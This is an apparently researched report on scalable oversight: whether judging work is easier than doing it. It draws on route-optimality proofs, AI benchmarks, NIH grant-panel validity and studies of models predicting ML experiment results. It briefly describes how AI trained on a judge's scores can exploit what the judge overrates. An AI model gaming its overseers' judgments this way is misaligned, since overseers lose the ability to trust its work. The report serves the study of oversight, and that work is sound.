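# Kinds of AI work where judging may be as hard as doing

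## What it means for judging to be as hard as doing

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily assess for themselves. Most of its methods assume that judging a piece of work takes less effort or skill than producing it. A manager who can tell good code from bad can direct programmers who write better code than the manager does. If the same holds for AI, people can keep training and correcting systems that outperform them. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. The alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that this holds in general. He thinks the intuition comes from looking only at problems whose solutions are easy to check.

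In this report, the generator is the person or AI system that produces a piece of work, and the judge is the person or AI system that assesses it. The verification gap is the advantage judging has over doing, either because it takes less effort or because it is more accurate for the same effort. Ground truth is the fact or outcome that settles whether the work was good.

### A short route and the shortest route

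Suppose a delivery firm wants a route through its 200 stops that is under 100 km long. If a planner proposes one, the firm can check it by adding up 200 distances. If the firm wants the shortest possible route instead, adding up the distances isn't enough. The firm must also confirm that no other route is shorter, and nobody knows a quick way to do that for any map.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, calls the two cases NP and co-NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, rather than, say, doubling with each added stop. "Is there a route under 100 km?" is in NP because a route under 100 km proves the "yes". co-NP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this route the shortest?" is in co-NP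 because a shorter route proves the "no".

Nobody knows a kind of short proof that can confirm a route is the shortest on every map, and there is reason to doubt that one exists. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that the question of whether a given route is the shortest is co-NP-complete, and De Biasi (2014), in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete*, gave a second proof. "Complete" means that the question is among the hardest in its class. If its yes answers always had short proofs, so would those of every problem in co-NP, and NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most theorists expect that the two classes differ, but this is unproved, as is the better-known expectation that some quickly checkable problems have no quick solution. The better-known question, P versus NP, was open in late November 2026, when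 Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, described a public attempt on it by a fleet of AI agents.

In a record computation, proving that a tour was the shortest possible took far longer than finding it. In December 2024 a team at the University of Waterloo sent Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University, a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun found a tour within an hour and a better one the next day, with a walking time of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days. The second tour was the best possible, but proving this took the team until March 2025 and an estimated 44 years of processor time in all.

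They could not compare the tour with every other possible tour. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Instead, they computed a lower bound on the length of every tour. They began with a looser problem, in which half a salesman may go down each branch of a fork. A computer can solve that version exactly, and its best solution is never longer than the best real tour. They then added rules that all real tours obey, and split the problem into cases, until the lower bound equaled the length of Helsgaun's tour. For most purposes, this proof would be unnecessary. The tour from the first hour was less than 0.1% longer than the optimum, and a firm that asks for "within 1% of the shortest" has a much easier claim to check.

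The difficulty of judging an answer also depends on what the generator supplies with it. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) worked from a computation that had taken more than 136 years of processor time. They stored the key steps of its optimality proof in a 32-megabyte file and wrote a program that checks the file in about 569 hours, roughly a two-thousandth of the original time. So an argument supplied with an answer can make judging easier than doing, even when judging the answer alone would not be. This works only where a compact argument exists, and no one has shown that every shortest-route problem has one.

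### Three ways for the gap to vanish

Judging may be as hard as doing, or harder. Judging whether a route is the shortest is one example. Leike gives another from cryptography, where anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very difficult to decide whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

Judging may also take little effort but be inaccurate. A person choosing a nutritional supplement spends a few minutes on the label and perhaps some weeks noticing how they feel. Neither tells them much about what is in the bottle, because finding that out takes laboratory equipment. Leike observes that such markets often fill with products that lack the ingredients or the benefits on the label.

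Judging can also be hard because the answer comes too late. In 2040, anyone will be able to check a forecast about that year within seconds and without error, but whoever has to act on the forecast must decide years earlier.

These failures need different remedies. More money or a cheaper judge helps with cost, but does little for accuracy unless the judge knows what to look for. The usual remedy for delay is to judge by an earlier sign, such as a plan's first-year results, but accuracy then depends on how well that sign predicts the eventual outcome. Improving accuracy can also raise the cost, since most judges can be somewhat more accurate if they spend more time. Calling a kind of work "easy to judge" therefore means little without specifying how accurately, at what cost and how soon it can be judged.

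### Two measurements

Few studies have recorded both how long a piece of work takes to do and how long it takes to judge. Two benchmarks from OpenAI come close, although OpenAI made them to test AI systems.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, in fields including law, finance, engineering and media. A task took an expert about seven hours on average, and the longest took several weeks. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked two or more unlabeled finished versions. Each comparison took over an hour. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. An automated grader trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time.

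Doing a task took at most seven times as long as judging one output, and a single verdict was not very reliable. To compensate, the researchers collected three outputs from each model for each task and had three people grade each output. Grading one model on one task therefore took nine comparisons and more than nine hours, which is longer than an expert needs to do the task.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning conference papers from scratch, without access to the original code. Grading one attempt by hand could take an expert tens of hours. People with doctorates in machine learning also attempted three of the papers, and after 48 hours of work the best of three attempts scored 41.4%. A complete replication would have taken them longer, so the gap between grading and doing is wider than these figures suggest. It is still small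 compared with the gap for a route planner, even though replication should be a favourable case for judging, since the original paper states the right results.

The researchers made grading manageable by dividing it into small checks. They worked with one of each paper's original authors to write a rubric, a tree of requirements that ends in items an expert could each check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 such items, about 416 per paper, and each rubric took several weeks to write. An AI judge could then use the rubrics to grade an attempt for about $66. It reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders (F1 balances wrongly passed items against wrongly failed ones, and random guessing scored 0.49). Most of the human effort in judging went into writing the rubrics, which can be reused for any number of attempts.

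In peer review, judging seems to take much less time than doing. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, counting all four reviewers. When two committees reviewed the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, which Leike considers an incredibly high rate for so little effort. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because judges who share a prejudice can make the same mistakes.

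### What an inaccurate judge is worth

Judge validity, written r, is the correlation between a judge's scores and the true quality of the work. At r = 1 the judge ranks everything correctly, and at r = 0 the scores carry no information. We can use r to calculate how much better the chosen work will be.

Take n candidates, such as ten grant proposals or ten answers from an AI model, and let the judge pick the one with the top score. Assume that true quality and the judge's scores both follow a normal distribution (jointly, so that their relation is a straight line), and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. If a candidate's score is s, its expected quality is then r × s. An r below 1 shrinks every score towards the average, because part of any high score is luck. The top score among n candidates has an expected value that depends only on n; call it e(n). The expected quality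 of the judge's pick is therefore

gain = r × e(n).

A perfect judge gains e(n), so r is the fraction of that gain a real judge achieves. For ten candidates, e(n) is 1.54, so a judge with r = 0.1 gains 0.15 standard deviations over picking at random, and one with r = 0.7 gains 1.08.

| Judge validity (r) | Picks the better of two | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 | Gain, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
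| 0.1 | 53% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 1.08 | 1.76 | 2.27 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Adding candidates is a poor substitute for improving the judge. Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates roughly doubles the gain at any level of validity, while raising validity from r = 0.1 to r = 0.7 multiplies it by seven. A judge with r = 0.1 would need more than 10<sup>25</sup> candidates to match the gain a judge with r = 0.7 gets from 10.

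Extra judges can do much better if their errors are independent. If 100 such judges each have a validity of 0.1, the average of their scores has a validity of about 0.71. If the judges share some of their errors, so that their scores correlate 0.25 with one another, the validity of the average never exceeds 0.20, however many judges take part. So whether a weak judge's errors are random or come from a bias shared with other judges can matter more than how weak the judge is.

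The same model gives a rough estimate of grader validity from the 71% agreement in *GDPval*. If we ignore ties and assume two equally good graders with independent errors, each would have a validity of about 0.78. This is best treated as an upper limit, since shared errors would produce the same agreement at a lower validity.

The formula has two practical limits. First, a judge's validity depends on the pool of candidates and drops when the pool narrows. If a judge's scores have a correlation of r = 0.7 with quality over all candidates, the correlation is only about 0.37 among the tenth that the judge scores highest. A panel can therefore be good at discarding weak proposals but much worse at choosing among the finalists. Second, the formula assumes that nobody made the candidates to suit the judge. Training an AI on a judge's scores violates this assumption because it favours whatever the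 judge overrates, so a validity measured before training may be too high.

A usable gap is a verification gap large enough for a given oversight scheme to distinguish better work from worse. The threshold value of r depends on the scheme. A scheme that averages thousands of independent verdicts can work with a validity that would be far too low for one irreversible decision.

### Six oversight schemes

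An oversight scheme is a procedure people use, often with help from AI, to assess or train an AI system. The six schemes below differ mainly in what is meant to give the judge an advantage.

Preference feedback trains an AI on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. OpenAI used about 50,000 comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The method relies on people recognising better work when they see it, without help and in the time they have for each comparison.

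Outcome reward trains an AI on a measured result, such as a passed test or a profit, so nobody has to assess the work itself. It relies on ground truth being available soon and with little effort. Sudoku puzzles meet this condition, and *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives them as a prime example of work that is slow to solve but trivial to check.

In critique assistance, an AI points out flaws in a piece of work and a human judge decides whether they are real. Leike reports that this helped people in one OpenAI study find 50% more flaws than they found alone. The method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, just as comparing two routes is easier than searching for a shorter one.

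In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. This method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, and that the argument will therefore narrow to a point the judge can settle.

Decomposition splits a judgement into smaller, easier ones and combines the answers, as the *PaperBench* rubrics do. It assumes that combining the answers does not require a judgement as hard as the original.

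A consistency check tests whether a system's answers contradict one another, which doesn't require knowing which answers are true. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening, at least one of these numbers is wrong. The method relies on poor work contradicting itself more often than good work does, so it fails when the errors are consistent with one another.

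### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Much of the AI literature makes a related distinction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier writing by Leike and places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree.

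Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy does not determine how hard it is to judge. Whether a route is the shortest is a crisp question, but answering it can take decades of processor time, and even a crisp forecast can be impossible to judge until the date arrives. Some fuzzy questions are easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can readily see whether a photograph contains a bus, although they would struggle to write down the criteria. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, which they consider common in AI safety research. The post *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes two sources of fuzziness: an unclear goal, and a clear goal when nobody can easily tell whether the work achieved it. More careful instructions can help with the first but not the second.

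Fuzzy tasks also have the least evidence. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that they rarely enter AI benchmarks because they are hard to grade, so published scores are skewed towards work that is much easier to check than to do. Evidence is scarce in training too. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that he and his colleagues at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on oversight methods for hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. They do not know why, but their best guess is that extra reasoning does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable labels, which leaves their methods nothing to improve.

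## Grant panels choosing which research to fund

For decades, research funders have decided which projects deserve money before anyone knows how the projects will turn out. Funders keep the scores they give, so researchers can compare those scores with what the projects produced. People who rate an AI system's research ideas face much the same problem, usually with less practice.

Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its most common grant, the R01, typically supports a single project for up to five years.

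### How a proposal gets its score

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes NIH's procedure. Three reviewers read each application in depth and give it preliminary scores. The applications with the better averages, usually about half, go on to a meeting of the full panel. After the discussion, every eligible panel member scores the application for its overall impact, and NIH averages these scores.

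NIH then converts the average into a percentile, which is the percentage of the panel's applications that scored as well or better. An application at the 5th percentile is therefore among the best 5%.

NIH's institutes make the final decisions. Until recently, they mostly funded applications in order of percentile until the money ran out. The cut-off, called the payline, was seldom beyond the 20th percentile and was close to the 10th at some institutes.

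### What the scores predict

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 R01 grants from 1980 to 2008, all with a percentile of 20 or better. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, and the citations those papers had received by the end of 2013. Each percentile point worse was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average. But grants with the same score varied so much that r² was only 0.0078 (r about 0.088). A more flexible model also explained only about 1% of the variance in citations.

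If we pick one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant will have the better score about 54% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.54), compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, a percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

The data came from an earlier study of 137,215 R01 grants, including those with worse percentiles. That study's results were much more favourable to the panels. After adjusting for the applicant's field, year, publication record and institution, a score one standard deviation worse (10.2 percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The drop was larger for the most influential work, with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations.

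The two results are compatible. The average grant in the earlier study earned 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 44 citations. The standard deviation across grants was 574, more than ten times as large. Grants with better scores earn noticeably more citations on average, but a score is of little use for predicting how any one grant will do.

A third study, *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014), followed a biomedical programme that received 2,063 applications and funded 227. It reports an r² of 0.44 between scores and citations, but this overstates how well scores predict the citations of a single project. The figure was calculated after averaging all the projects that had the same score, which left 21 data points and removed most of the variation between projects. The study also compared single projects with better and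 worse scores, and that test implies an r of only about 0.18, or an r² of about 0.03.

Judging these projects took far less work than carrying them out. In the programme Gallo and colleagues studied, a panel of about ten reviewers dealt with 25 applications in two days, or 0.8 reviewer-days of meeting time per application. Reading the applications beforehand took extra time, but the projects ran for four years. The programme received nine applications for every one it funded, so each award took about seven reviewer-days of meetings, and nine teams of applicants each wrote a full proposal. When reviewers compare two fundable projects, however, their verdict is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

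### Correcting for the proposals nobody funded

Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of the panels, argue that studies of funded grants cannot test whether peer review works, mainly because such studies leave out most of the proposals. Of the 39,337 new R01 applications that the centre handled in 2007 and 2008, NIH funded 17%, and 97% of the funded applications had a percentile of 30 or better. If panels are good at rejecting weak proposals, a study of only funded grants will not show it.

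This is range restriction, the effect mentioned earlier in which validity drops in a narrower pool. Lindner and Nakamura cite a test for selecting trainee pilots, whose scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training. Among the 13% of applicants with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18.

They also object that the few poorly scored proposals that get funded are not typical of poorly scored proposals. About 15% of awards went to applications that NIH would not have funded if it had strictly followed the scores, and staff had picked these because they saw promise in them. NIH also negotiates with applicants after the review, when they can correct weaknesses and drop flawed experiments, so the project improves but its score stays the same. Both practices probably make the scores look less informative than they are.

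Range restriction is the easiest of these problems to correct for, at least roughly. The percentiles in Fang's sample have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. If all applicants had percentiles, these would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29, roughly five times as large. The correction requires assuming that the relation between score and citations is the same straight line for all applicants, with the same scatter around it.

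Take the variance in citations among Fang's grants as 100 units. The scores account for 0.78 units and everything else for 99.22. Spreading the scores five times as widely multiplies their contribution by 25, to 19.5 units, and leaves the rest unchanged. The scores then account for 16% of the new total, and r is the square root of that share, about 0.41. In general, if the full group's scores are u times as spread out as the restricted group's,

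corrected r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

A panel with r = 0.41 would pick the better of two random applications about 63% of the time.

The earlier study's scores were almost twice as spread out as Fang's, so they can be used to test the assumption that scores and citations have a straight-line relation. If they do, r in that wider group should be about 0.16. The study's own figures (5.3 fewer citations per percentile point, before any adjustments) imply an r of only 0.09. The relation is steepest among the very best scores and then flattens, so the corrected r of 0.41 is probably too high. Starting the correction from the wider group instead gives about 0.26.

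That figure may be too low, because the wider group contains more of the hand-picked exceptions, which did better than their scores suggested. Among the roughly 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations. The correction can also fall short. In the pilot example, if the test scores followed a normal distribution, the formula would raise 0.18 to only about 0.39, far below the true 0.64.

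With citations as the measure of quality, a reasonable guess for the validity of NIH panels over all applications is 0.26 to 0.41. This is a guess because nobody can observe what the rejected projects would have produced with the money. Lindner and Nakamura say that a proper test would have to fund projects at random across the whole range of scores, and that no one had yet run one.

### Whether other reviewers would agree

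Agreement between reviewers is easier to study than accuracy because it doesn't require waiting for research results. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the quality of the applications, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. According to UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer's scores matched the strengths and weaknesses they listed, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

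Range restriction matters here too, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) analysed 2,076 applications from the full range. Two reviewers' scores for the same application had a correlation of 0.34. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61, so differences between applications accounted for 61% of the variation in those averages. When the analysis included only the best two-thirds of the applications, the estimated agreement fell to zero.

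They warn against reading such zeros as proof that peer review is arbitrary, and they are right about the process as a whole. Part of the drop in their data is also an artefact, because they chose the best applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Pier's study doesn't have this flaw, since new reviewers scored applications that NIH had already selected. The study is small, and the true agreement could be as high as 0.14, but it suggests that reviewers agree very little within the range where funding decisions are made.

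Discussion doesn't solve this. In slides on the same project, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so each panel had converged on its own view. For an oversight scheme, such shared errors are worse than open disagreement.

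The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found similar numbers outside the US, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, and a funder would need an estimated 8 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Specialists in the proposal's field disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although they may have received the most complex applications. More thorough reviews were associated with only 6% less disagreement. Reviewers' lasting habits, such as strictness, explained just 3% of the variation in disagreement, so training or replacing the harshest reviewers would not help much.

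Reviewers for some funders agree more closely. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among experts assessing proposals for an EU fellowship and training programme. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite another study that found a single-reviewer reliability of 0.80, but several others they cite found values near 0.2.

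Random disagreement among reviewers also weakens the correlation between scores and citations. If NIH's final scores are about as reliable as the average of three preliminary ones (0.61), we can estimate the correlation for an unlimited number of similar reviewers by dividing r by √0.61 (about 0.78). This raises the range from 0.26–0.41 to about 0.33–0.52. Extra reviewers would help, but most of the variation in citations would remain unexplained. Much of it probably depends on things no reviewer could have known when the panel met.

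### Citations as a stand-in for quality

All these estimates treat citations as a true measure of research quality, which they are not. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite a paper because it supports their own argument, and that studies with striking positive results are cited more than equally relevant studies with small or null effects. They add that even papers with more than 1,000 citations are often impossible to reproduce. If citations are a noisy measure, panels may be better at recognising good research than the correlations suggest.

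Citations could also make panels look better than they are. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while paylines became stricter. Later grants therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, even if the panels have no skill. This objection largely doesn't apply to the earlier study, in which the link between scores and citations was just as strong among grants from the same panel and year.

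Prestige is harder to rule out, because reviewers may favour famous applicants and other scientists may cite them more, whatever the quality of the work. When the earlier study controlled for the applicant's publication record, the link with citations weakened by about a quarter. Also controlling for experience, past grants and institution made almost no further difference. Most of the link therefore remains, but a reputation that these measures miss could still explain part of it.

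In the programme Gallo and colleagues studied, 30% of the funded projects produced 89% of the citations. When returns are this uneven, a panel is useful mostly if it can find the few exceptional projects. The earlier study gives some reason for optimism, since scores predicted the most-cited papers better than they predicted citations in general. Grants with percentiles near zero produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, a difference about as large as the average number of such papers per grant.

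### Drawing lots among the good proposals

If panels can reject weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, they could stop trying to rank them. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that NIH then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. According to UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and her co-authors also recommend a lottery among the proposals left after reviewers eliminate the weaker ones.

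Reviewers seem to agree more about which applications to reject than about which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* tested whether pairs of reviewers placed an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold. They did for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

Choosing grants by lottery would still reduce citations, despite the tiny r². Suppose a funder can afford half of the applications in the top 20%. Choosing the better-scored half improves the average percentile by about five points compared with a random draw. At 9.6 citations per point, that is 48 more citations per grant, or about 16% of the average in the earlier study. Using that study's adjusted estimates, the benefit is roughly 8% to 14%. Since panels produce the scores anyway, a lottery is better only if it saves enough reviewing time, or removes enough bias,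 to make up for the lost citations.

Lotteries also produce better evidence about panels' judgment. Random draws avoid hand-picked exceptions, so a funder that recorded the scores before the draw could later check whether they predicted how well the research turned out. A lottery restricted to the top 20% would test this only for high-scoring proposals. To measure how well panels reject weak ones, a funder would have to fund some proposals it expects to fail.

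NIH has moved away from strict ranking but has not moved towards random selection. Under its funding strategy for decisions from January 2026, institutes weigh peer review together with health priorities, the research workforce and available funds (NIH, 2025). They may no longer use paylines (NIH, 2026). In August 2026, NIH proposed going further by reporting peer review outcomes in only three categories: "Most Competitive" for the top 25%, "Competitive" for the next 25%, and "Not Discussed" for the rest. It invited comments on the proposal until October 13 (*Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes*, NIH, 2026).

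Broad categories fit the evidence that reviewers can't reliably separate the best proposals. Under this strategy, though, NIH staff and institute directors still have to choose within the top category. Staff may be able to add information, since in the earlier study the few proposals they chose despite very poor scores did unusually well. But those were rare exceptions, and staff may not be as good at choosing among hundreds of proposals that all look strong.

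## Predicting which machine-learning research will succeed

Machine-learning research allows a cleaner test of judges than grant-making does. Many experiments finish within hours or weeks and produce a score on a benchmark (a standard test), so nobody has to use citations as a measure of quality. AI systems also now propose experiments and judge the proposals, so the results of testing judges are directly relevant to oversight.

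### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for this kind of prediction in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question describes a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The judge must say which method did better on most of the benchmarks in the published results. The test set has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

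For 45 of the pairs, all on language processing, the researchers recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics. Experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool that finds and summarises related papers was right on 29 (64.4%). Even the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, was right only 60% of the time.

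With so few pairs, the experts' figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so they may have some skill. But they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Each expert sided with the majority of their own group 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between reviewers at a leading conference. That majority includes the expert's own vote, so five people tossing coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time.

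### Why training on past outcomes helped

On the full test set, the trained system was right 77% of the time. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% when given the same related papers, and other leading models of the time scored about the same.

These low scores partly reflect a strict scoring rule. The researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, so 51.9% may reflect some skill. On a subset of 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 without the related papers scored 42%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, which suggests that its choice often depended on the order. Training may therefore have raised scores partly by making choices more consistent.

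Consistent guessing gets only 50%, though, so any accuracy above that must come from what the model learned about outcomes. It learned from 6,000 comparisons labelled with the right answer, whereas a researcher sees the results of a few dozen projects in which they had a stake, and seldom writes down a prediction first. The answers mattered more than the explanations, since training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning left it at 48%. Knowledge of the field seems to matter too, since training on the same comparisons raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

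The model might also have learned to rely on superficial cues, such as which method is more specialised. To test this, Wen and colleagues had an AI suggest possible cues and kept 289 of them. The trained system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it did not, so cues probably explain some but not all of its success. The strictest test used 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. The system got 21 right (63.6%), but 33 pairs are again too few for a firm conclusion.

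Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found the same pattern with a much smaller model. After training on past outcomes, the model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without such training. Their main test is easier in one respect, because the training and test ideas come from the same years.

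### Predicting how much an idea will help

A model can choose the better of two ideas without knowing how good either one is. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, instead had models predict the score each idea would produce. The ideas were for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models, with problems such as recognising dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. Starting from a middling solution to each competition, three AI models each proposed 12 changes, wrote the code and ran it, for a total of 288 ideas. The researchers dropped 19 because of failed runs or unusable predictions and analysed the other 269.

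Five models, none specially trained for the task, received the existing code and its score, the idea, and the code change. To combine results across competitions, the researchers measured each change in score in standard deviations of the changes in that competition.

| Model | R² | Share of the best idea's gain | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 64% | 78% |
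| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 62% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 42% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 36% | 69% |

The share of the gain is the judge validity r, the square root of R². For Opus 5.5, r is √0.49, or 0.70. A laboratory that ran only the idea Opus 5.5 ranked first would get, on average, 70% of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. However, the actual outcomes were not normally distributed: most ideas made little difference and a few made a large one. The true share therefore depends heavily on whether the model identifies those few.

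Opus 5.5 predicted the effects of some changes accurately. In a competition to predict which requests for a free pizza would succeed, Fable 5.1 suggested using a column that shows whether the giver's username is known. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would improve the score by 2.96 standard deviations, and it improved by 2.75. But in the dog-breed competition, Opus 5.5 predicted that a much stronger penalty on large weights in the starting classifier would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, and the change raised it by 1.00. Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.94 on one competition to 0.39 on another, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. A model's average validity is therefore a poor guide to how well it will predict results on a new problem.

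The study's design probably overstates the models' skill. The researchers asked for half the ideas to make the score worse while still looking like honest proposals, which widens the range of outcomes and so raises r. If the predictions for serious candidates were only half as spread out, the range-restriction formula used for grant panels would put Opus 5.5's r at about 0.44. But the researchers ran each idea only once, and random variation between runs would lower even a perfect judge's R².

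Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5. But a good forecaster with incomplete information should do this too, because very large results are partly due to luck or to details nobody could foresee. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the slope of predictions against outcomes equals R². Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61, which is higher than its R² of 0.49. Dividing its R² by this slope gives the slope of outcomes against predictions, about 0.80. So when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8. Someone who has only the predictions should therefore shrink them, whichever of the five models made them.

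The models' predictions for their own ideas were no more optimistic than other models' predictions for those ideas (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08). This is encouraging for schemes in which one model both proposes and judges. But nobody had trained the models to propose ideas that receive high predictions, and such training could make the predictions less reliable.

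### What changed between the two tests

In Wen and colleagues' test, models without special training performed near chance. Sixteen months later, such models could predict the direction of most changes. A validity of 0.70 corresponds to picking the better of two randomly chosen ideas 75% of the time, close to the 77% that Wen and colleagues reached only with special training.

Models have improved, but these figures can't show by how much. Wen and colleagues' judges compared summaries of two separate methods, while the newer models saw working code and judged one change to it. The three strongest models did worse when they couldn't see the code change. The newer test also included ideas meant to fail, and it didn't count answers as wrong when they depended on presentation order. The Kaggle competitions are old and public, so the models had probably read many solutions to them during training,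 a problem Wen and colleagues limited by using publication dates. Bansal and colleagues tested no human experts, so it is unclear whether a specialist would have done better than Opus 5.5.

Whether extra reasoning helps may matter for oversight more generally. It raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest, and it also helped the other two strongest models. Leike guessed that extra reasoning does not help on hard fuzzy tasks. This result is compatible with that guess because predicting a benchmark score is a crisp task, though a difficult one.

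### Ratings before and after the work

Many systems that generate research ideas choose among them by rating qualities such as novelty and excitement. These ratings can change once someone carries out the idea. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by an AI model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

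Reviewers rated the AI's ideas above the experts' before anyone carried them out. Afterwards, scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the AI's lead disappeared. Random errors in the first ratings would largely average out across each group. The pattern suggests that reviewers shared a tendency to overrate something more common in the AI's proposals, which adding more reviewers would not have corrected.

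### Research judged by people who knew the answer

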